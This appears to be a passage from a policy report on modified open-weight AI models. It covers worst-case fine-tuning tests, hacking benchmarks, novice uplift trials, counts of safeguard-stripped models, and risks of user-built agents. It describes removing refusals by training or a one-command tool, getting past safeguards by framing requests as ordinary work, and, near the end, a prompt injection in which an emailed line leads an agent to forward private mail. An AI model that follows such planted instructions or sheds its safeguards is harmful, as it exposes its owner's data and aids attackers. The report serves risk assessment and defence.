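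*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the released model with a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, and it did so with the security material already removed. Moonshot's figures cover only the model as released, not how quickly further training could restore the missing 9.5 points. The weights became public in November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to restore them. Text about computer security is also much easier to find than text about biological weapons.

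## Tests of how much harm a modified model could help with

A model that has lost its refusals is only as dangerous as the help it can give. Researchers estimate that help with two kinds of test. In one, experts train and equip a model to do as well as possible on dangerous tasks, which puts a rough upper bound on what an attacker could get from it. The other measures uplift, the difference a model makes to people's performance, by having people with no relevant experience attempt a task with or without one. The upper bound holds only until somebody finds a better method than the testers used. The uplift figure applies only to the models in the trial and to people with similar practice to the participants.

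### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its engineers tried to make the larger one, with about 120 billion weights, as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker can change it.

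"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the means to collect specialised training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. Such a person could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

The engineers first removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and in-house biology questions. They also trained it to find mistakes in published laboratory protocols, because this was the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. They had o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model earlier that year, insert the mistakes. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the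 flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model still beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the others. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

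Training for hacking achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it completed nothing on five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from weak general skills as an agent: the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program, but probably not for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

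These results supported release because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices enough additional help to create a known biological threat. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too. Other open-weight models were close behind gpt-oss, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had not given those models the same dangerous training, which would have raised their scores, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

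The comparison with o3 is now a poor guide to newer models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by July it was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Knowing that a model is weaker than o3 is of little use to a developer assessing the open-weight models of late 2026, many of which are far stronger. The upper bound for gpt-oss itself may also be higher now, because anyone who kept a copy of the weights can try again with better tools. Wallace and colleagues concede that their datasets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that restoring the biology documents filtered out of pretraining might have added ability.

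A cheaper experiment earlier the same year had suggested that the upper bound depends on the model's starting point. Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton reported in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) that eight processor-hours, or $24 at $3 an hour, were enough to raise an agent's score on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting level. Their challenges were easier than OpenAI's professional set, and their model had more room to improve than gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively as an agent.

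### GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai had let the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments, and the model did well enough to worry the company. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners.

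*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2, its open-weight model from June, on more and more varied tasks. AI agents built many of the practice environments because the company needed more than its staff could write. Z.ai measured a rise from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known software flaws. The company wanted a model that was better at programming and could also find flaws, but it apparently did not expect the model's ability to exploit them to improve so much.

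That rise is hard to reconcile with the gpt-oss study, in which further training barely improved hacking. Z.ai's model was about six times as large, and its training covered long tasks, which gpt-oss did badly. The gpt-oss result was therefore a finding about one model and one team's methods. GLM-5.2 was already public, so another well-funded laboratory could in principle have done what Z.ai did. A non-expert could not have done the training but no longer needs to, because Z.ai has published the trained model.

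ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and tries to write an attack. The test runs the attack and awards up to 16 points, with full marks if it would let an attacker run any code. Several organisations have used ExploitBench on these models, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested both GLM models in October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The table gives the models' scores as a share of the available points.

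| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | – | – |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% | 32.6% | – |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute made only one attempt, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. In all three tests, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage on eight flaws and could run arbitrary code on seven of them. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the most advanced stage on one flaw, and GLM-5.2 on none.

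Anthropic announced the closed model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, reports that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the rates as 12% and 14%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so these attempts do not show that either model was better.

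Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as reckless. Anthropic's capability results are easier to trust because Z.ai's own scores and the Japanese scores also show a very strong model. The comparison of safeguards needs more care because Anthropic chose the attacks and built one of the two defences.

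CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards weak. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in any of ten tasks that had it build exploits step by step. A person with bad intentions therefore only had to describe the job as ordinary technical work. These figures matter less for people who run the weights themselves, because they can train away the remaining refusals.

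The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer operations, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. It completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes the model moving from one compromised application to internal services, coordinating several machines and repairing its own scripts. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

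Memory may account for part of GLM-5.3's skill. In another Irregular test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. The model could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, which would not be possible with a program it had never seen. The Japanese institute similarly notes that the flaws in ExploitBench are public, so the model may have read about them. It adds that an attack on V8 alone would still have to get through a real browser's other protections.

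All these organisations tested GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. Irregular used the official version, and Anthropic bypassed the safeguards without retraining the model. The results are therefore closer to a lower bound on what a modified GLM-5.3 could do.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The adaptation buffer that Helen Toner describes can last only as long as open models trail closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in mid-2026. It gave open and closed models the same tasks, found the earlier closed model that performed about as well as each open one, and counted the months between their release dates:

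lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those for someone with more than ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

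The longer lag comes from simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long job.

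A lag measured in months can hide a large gap in ability. AISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest advances AISI had recorded in April, so by June the best closed models were far ahead of that February model. CAISI reported ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The apparent narrowing of the lag also rests on a handful of models, and one strong or disappointing release could change it.

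Later releases have so far kept roughly to the shorter lag. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, matched an Anthropic model from June, which implies the same lag. Both figures are for hacking, and the lag in biology may differ.

A test result can go out of date within weeks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 could not run arbitrary code through any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest closed models did so through an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that fears about open weights might be exaggerated. But GLM-5.3, announced less than a month after K3, later ran arbitrary code through seven flaws in the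 Japanese test.

Kimi K3 also completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

AISI's method leaves out customisation almost entirely. The institute made no special effort to get the best from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. If an outsider can add two months' worth of progress by tuning a model or building a better scaffold, the real lag is two months shorter. Lower costs also narrow the gap. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so somebody using an open model can make more attempts for the same money, and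 many more with DeepSeek.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of what novices can do with AI in a real laboratory found no clear benefit. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and ran the trial from June to August 2025.

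That measure was the share of participants who completed the core set of tasks: four of 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without (6.6%). A standard 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI, calculated from these counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The trial therefore does not rule out that AI doubles the completion rate.

A trial of this size could reliably detect only a large effect. It would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI had raised the true rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The result is good evidence that the assistants of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence on whether they helped a few people, which could still matter in biology.

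The secondary results suggest AI may have helped slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish.

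Small gains on each step could add up. If a job has three independent steps and AI raises the chance of success on each from 40% to 56%, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 17.6%. That 11-point gain is above the upper end of the trial's interval, so either AI helped less than this on each step or it mainly helped people who then failed at something else.

The participants used general assistants from the leading AI companies, not models tuned for laboratory work. This is a serious limitation when applying the results to customised models. A specialist model might have given better advice, though it could not have improved the participants' manual skill.

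### Novices at a computer

Novices gain much more when the whole task is done on a computer. In another trial from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave people without biology training eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts working without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

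The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. Judging by the scores, the novices may have asked poor questions, ignored correct answers or talked the model out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information, although they were using ordinary commercial models with safeguards.

Earlier trials of written work support the same conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. In May 2025 Anthropic asked small groups of people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic gave its participants a version without safeguards, so this is one of the few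 trials of a model altered in a way relevant to this report. But Anthropic altered its own closed model and did not retrain it to be better at biology.

Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry out an attack. Graders can check whether a protocol contains the right steps, but not whether its author would notice a contaminated sample or keep cells alive for a week. These trials measure an earlier part of the work than the laboratory trial does.

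Comparable trials of hacking are hard to find. AISI's short tasks come closest, because the institute grades them by the experience a person would need, with 18 tasks for technical non-experts and 25 for people with one to three years in security. If a model solves one of these tasks alone, a beginner with the right set-up could get the same result. The grades don't measure how many beginners could arrange that set-up or choose a suitable target.

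### Why the results differ

Skill in handling a model explains part of the gap between expert tests and novice trials, as the Japanese institute accidentally demonstrated. When it first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, less than its predecessor. According to the logs, the model had never submitted an attack for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws. Staff changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was fed back to it, and the average rose to 8.34. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute could not tell which of the three changes was responsible.

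A novice who got the first result might well have decided that the model was useless. But the fix was a few settings, which anybody could copy once a more skilled person had written them down. The same is true of a tuned model or a good scaffold. One expert can do the difficult part of customisation and share the result with thousands of others, so trials that give novices ordinary assistants may understate what novices could do with a package prepared by someone else. None of these trials gave participants such a package.

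Practical laboratory skill does not spread in this way. A model can explain how to handle cells, but the user has to carry out the procedure, wait days for a result and work out what went wrong from what they can see. Better models could still help by recognising mistakes in photographs or giving clearer instructions. But when a model's score on written biology questions rises, its users' success in the laboratory should rise by less, as the two trials from February suggest.

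Hacking has far less of this friction. An agent runs the tools itself, learns within seconds whether an attack has worked and tries again if it hasn't. The Japanese institute's full run of 41 flaws took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or roughly $17 per flaw, and nobody had to guide the model. For tasks like these, experts' results are a reasonable guide to what a less skilled user could get with the same scaffold. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, is much too large for a home computer, but people can rent the processors or pay a hosting service by the token, and attackers have reportedly run open-weight models on hijacked cloud servers.

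The novice trials also tested older models. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025, the month gpt-oss came out, and published six months later. A computer can repeat an automated test overnight, but a laboratory trial takes months of people's time, so the best evidence about ordinary users will usually concern models the leading companies have already replaced. If newer models give novices more help with biology, this evidence would be slow to show it.

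Expert tests leave out much of what makes real crime difficult. A hacker must find a target worth attacking, avoid detection and turn access into money or damage. Someone with a flawless protocol for a pathogen must still buy materials without attracting attention. A model may help with these steps too, but ExploitBench doesn't score them, and neither OpenAI's biology tests nor the Japanese institute's run measured them.

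## Counts of modified models and how widely they are used

The damage modified models could do depends on how many people have them, as well as on what each can do. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. The site held 3,273,389 public model pages on 26 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), up from about 1.9 million in mid-2025. Huang (2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), who runs the chip maker Nvidia, put the number of users at more than 18 million in September, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

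### What researchers can count

The simplest measure is the number of model pages, but it exaggerates the variety of models. The same model often has a separate page for each compressed format, and many pages hold experiments that hardly anyone but their author has used. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that it hosted more than 2 million public models, about half of which had fewer than 200 total downloads each.

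Researchers can also trace which models descend from which, because builders can name the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these declarations to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants. Of the 18 that came directly from it, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantised copies. Naming the original model is optional, however, and many builders leave it out. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 if it includes every model tagged "Qwen".

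Downloads come closer to measuring use. Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than a million models but only 2.4% of downloads. Automated downloads were harder to exclude. For example, one popular program for running language models fetches a small, outdated model whenever its developers test it, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To limit such distortion, the main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

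Even cleaned download figures can overstate or understate use. A job that starts on a fresh rented computer every morning may download the same model 365 times a year, while a company that serves a model to 100,000 customers may download it only once. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, therefore treats downloads as a measure of distribution, not adoption. Private use cannot be observed, because open-weight models can run offline and, as NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes, their developers cannot see what anyone asks them.

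Another approach is to search public code for programs that call a particular model. A match shows that somebody at least tried to build something with it. But the search misses private code, and a match could come from either a service with thousands of customers or an abandoned weekend project.

### Who supplies the models people download

A tiny fraction of models accounts for about half of all downloads on Hugging Face. The company attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of all models, but this appears to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues, whose research the company draws on, give the same 49.6% for the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. Those are about 0.15% of the models on the site. The least downloaded models, of which there are more than a million, together account for 2.4% of downloads, or roughly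 50 each.

Among those 2,875 popular models, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% in the years up to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69% to 37%. Most of the independents' rise came in 2023, when their share reached 34%, and it has barely moved since 2024. Image generators had recently become free to download in 2023, and thousands of hobbyists were publishing add-ons for particular artistic styles. The capable open-weight language models of 2025 and 2026 came too late to have caused most of the rise.

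Many independent developers publish modified models without training anything. They quantise a model that a company has released, or convert it to a format that runs easily on a home computer. Longpre and colleagues found that three online groups specialising in this work accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The smaller copies can greatly help users whose computers could not hold the original, but they can do nothing that the original could not and usually perform slightly worse. Repackaging therefore gives more people access to an ability without improving it, which in Pilz and colleagues' terms is an access effect with no performance effect.

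Other independents do fine-tune models, and some of the results are probably better than the original at their intended task. Download counts cannot show how many, because people may choose a model for its small file size or early release. Hugging Face cites research that found engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so many of the site's millions of pages are for models that people have stopped using.

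Total downloads also don't show how far chatbot-like abilities have spread. Text generators made up only a fifth of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail. Image generators had a slightly larger share, as did tools that classify or index text. The median downloaded model had 406 million weights in 2025, not much more than the 326 million of 2023. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period because a minority of users with powerful machines downloaded much larger models. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images.

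### What changes from parent to derivative

Laufer and colleagues also compared models' licence labels with those of their parents. The licence had changed in 15% of about 320,000 comparisons, and most changes were from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the licence. Derivatives with a different licence most often carry Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences that allow almost any use. A builder who makes this change may be breaching Google's terms, and the next person to build on the model may not know about the original restrictions.

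Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parent models. A third of all models have no model card, the document in which developers describe a model's uses, limits and risks. Most derivatives have one, but it is on average about half as long as the parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. A school or clinic that picks a fourth-generation derivative will probably find less information about it than about the original, even though more people have altered it.

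Chan and colleagues expected customisation to help speakers of neglected languages, but Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents, and that the shift is overwhelmingly towards English. Volunteers may still be doing good work in smaller languages that would be hard to see in a count of the whole site. The study also relied on labels written by the builders, who may list only the language they tested, and it did not test how well the models worked in any language.

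### Models without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of models with their safeguards removed, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, collected everything that known producers had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, 30% of which it classified as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 originals, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, or 2.4 for each original.

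Stripping and copying are mostly the work of different people. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them alone made 36%, using a partly automated process and taking requests from the public. The number of copies per original, 2.4 on average, also varies widely between producers. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Models from all other producers averaged fewer than two copies each.

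The share of new uploads in this group built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs thinks producers choose Alibaba's Qwen models mainly because they are widely available. About 41% of the models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Models this small are much weaker than the far larger GLM-5.3, so the number of stripped models is a poor guide to how much dangerous ability is in circulation.

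In late 2025 a free tool let people remove a model's safeguards with a single command. Before that, removing them required some knowledge of how a model works inside. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool probably explains only part of this rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so other methods produced roughly 155 a month, which is also well above the earlier average. Some of those may have been made with the tool but not labelled, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them.

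10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use a safeguard-stripped model, recommend one or select one by default. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the tool's release, so the surge in new models cannot have started it. 10a Labs links the growth to easier installation. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention a free service that downloads and starts a model with one command, and those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because the free service offers it ready to install.

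The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, which would have increased the number of new applications of every kind. Comparing these applications with ones built on ordinary models would help separate the two causes.

The researchers classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Their definition covers tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators, while 37% were general chatbots. An AI model did the classification, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. If it wrongly marked one in ten harmless applications as malicious and missed no malicious ones, the true share would be about 17%. Most of the applications seem to have few followers. They average about seven stars each, GitHub's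 equivalent of bookmarks.

### Why the counts differ

In August 2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues) reported 11,598 uncensored models. The later count by 10a Labs, 11,635 originals and copies, is close only by coincidence, because the two teams counted different things over different periods.

Lin and colleagues used 2,436 models that they had already labelled as censored or uncensored to train a program to classify others from their descriptions, parent models and training data. The program could mark a model tuned on a collection of harmful answers as uncensored even if the model's page never used the word. On models with known labels, the program was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search. The test somewhat favours the program, because the researchers had taken many of the labels from the same descriptions that the program used.

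The count also includes text models that never had proper safeguards. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are ordinary releases by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. Those seven had about 73 million downloads, roughly two-fifths of the total for all 11,598 models. The total therefore greatly overstates the demand for models whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

Later counts use narrower labels. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method that edits the weights controlling refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with at least one of three common tags.

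| Source | Date of data | What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without proper safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Autumn 2025 | Text models found by keywords, among them "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and harmful datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
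| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |

A search by tag misses models whose makers used other tags or none, so the lower figures for mid-2026 do not mean that the supply has shrunk. The most useful count of separately altered models is the 3,471 originals, though that figure is nine months old. If producers have kept up the pace of early 2026, they have added about 3,000 since then.

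The counts of applications differ for similar reasons. Lin and colleagues found 229 on GitHub in mid-2025, a seventh of the later total. At 140 to 188 new applications a month, eight months would add between 1,100 and 1,500, so growth could account for much of the increase. The rest may come from the broader definition, which includes applications that only recommend a stripped model.

The models mostly behave as labelled. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of models and found that the uncensored models in the sample answered 69% of harmful requests and the censored ones 23%. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content, so many still refuse some requests.

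### Platform rules and takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not clearly break this rule, because the altered model may have other purposes. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different developer's version also stayed up, although the developer said it had been tested by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

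Lin and colleagues report that enforcement depends largely on user complaints. Only 16.5% of the models on their list carried the site's warning that the content was not for all audiences. If the site judges models mainly by how people advertise them, uploaders can avoid enforcement by choosing less conspicuous names.

Platforms also tend to take models down after others have copied them. By then, several accounts may have repackaged the model, and users may have it on their own computers. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had spread from Hugging Face to other large platforms. One of the three accounts that made most of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. It had published 936 copies, and the researchers say more remain elsewhere.

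Copies of a model can remain available even when a platform has an obvious reason to remove it. In November 2026 Hugging Face disabled five model pages whose files contained hidden tampering, such as a Windows trojan that gives an outsider control of the computer. People had already downloaded the files 2,428 times, and Faisal reports that one copy was still available from another service. Two of the five pages offered "uncensored" models, so people looking for a model without safeguards may be putting their own computers at risk.

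10a Labs argues that acting against a few repackaging accounts would affect availability more than pursuing the many people who make the originals. The effect might not last, because repackaging is largely automatic and other accounts could take it over. But if builders mostly choose models they can install with one command, removing models stripped of safeguards from the services that offer this should at least deter casual users. It would do little to stop determined criminals, who can remove the safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is still a gap between criminals doing this themselves and offering the models to everyone.

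A complete ban would also affect defenders. According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), security teams use models without safeguards to investigate software flaws, and Woodward accepts that they are effective for this. The developer of the tool that automated the removal of safeguards says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but nobody can check this while private use is invisible. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research underlies the most common removal method, wants developers to look for ways to let people customise models without removing every safeguard.

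The tool's developer told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep the tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face remove the models people make with it.

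## Studies of agents built by ordinary users

People can also customise AI without producing a new model, by connecting an existing one to their own accounts and tools. This gives them an agent that works for one person or one office. Counts of customised models don't include these agents, and evidence about them comes from company figures, security audits and a few experiments.

### How a beginner assembles an agent

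OpenClaw, the agent that researchers studied most in 2026, is a free program that people run on their own computers and control by text message. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes its central part, the gateway, which links messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram to a language model. When the owner sends a message, the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's skills and the list of permitted tools, and passes them to the model. The agent can then run programs on the owner's computer.

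Installing it used to require typing commands. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, finds any ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and models already on the computer, and lets users choose most other settings in a conversation with the agent, according to InfoQ (2026). A self-employed music teacher who wanted help with email and lesson bookings would grant the agent a new permission at each step.

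| Step | What the teacher permits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | The program sends text to the model's supplier and spends the teacher's money | Private mail reaches another company, or an agent stuck in a loop runs up a bill |
| Write instructions | The agent acts in the teacher's name | "Deal with parents' requests" does not say whose requests count, or which ones |
| Connect email and calendar | The agent reads and sends messages and moves appointments | Anyone who can email the teacher can put text in front of the model |
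| Add a skill | The agent follows a stranger's instructions and runs their code | The code steals passwords |
| Leave it running | The agent acts while nobody is watching | A mistake goes unnoticed for hours |

The teacher's instructions go into text files that OpenClaw gives the model at every turn. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) points out that the agent can edit these files, including its own operating instructions. By default, an agent on a personal computer can also access all the files, credentials and services there. A skill consists of a script and a written description of how to use it. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, lets an agent find and add other skills without asking. The owner may therefore not have chosen every skill the agent uses.

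By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist of tasks, such as looking for new mail. If each heartbeat uses 20,000 tokens at $2 per million, an agent with nothing to do costs almost $2 a day.

A stranger posing as a parent could email the teacher a question about Thursday's lesson, followed by a line telling the agent to confirm the booking by forwarding the past week's messages to another address. At the agent's next scheduled check, the model receives this line and the teacher's instructions together as text, and it may follow the stranger's instruction instead of the teacher's. This attack is known as prompt injection. The attacker needs no password, because the teacher has already given the agent permission to send mail.

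The teacher could prevent this leak by letting the agent write drafts but not send them. This works even when the model is fooled, but the teacher then has to approve every reply, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save.

### From custom GPTs to personal agents

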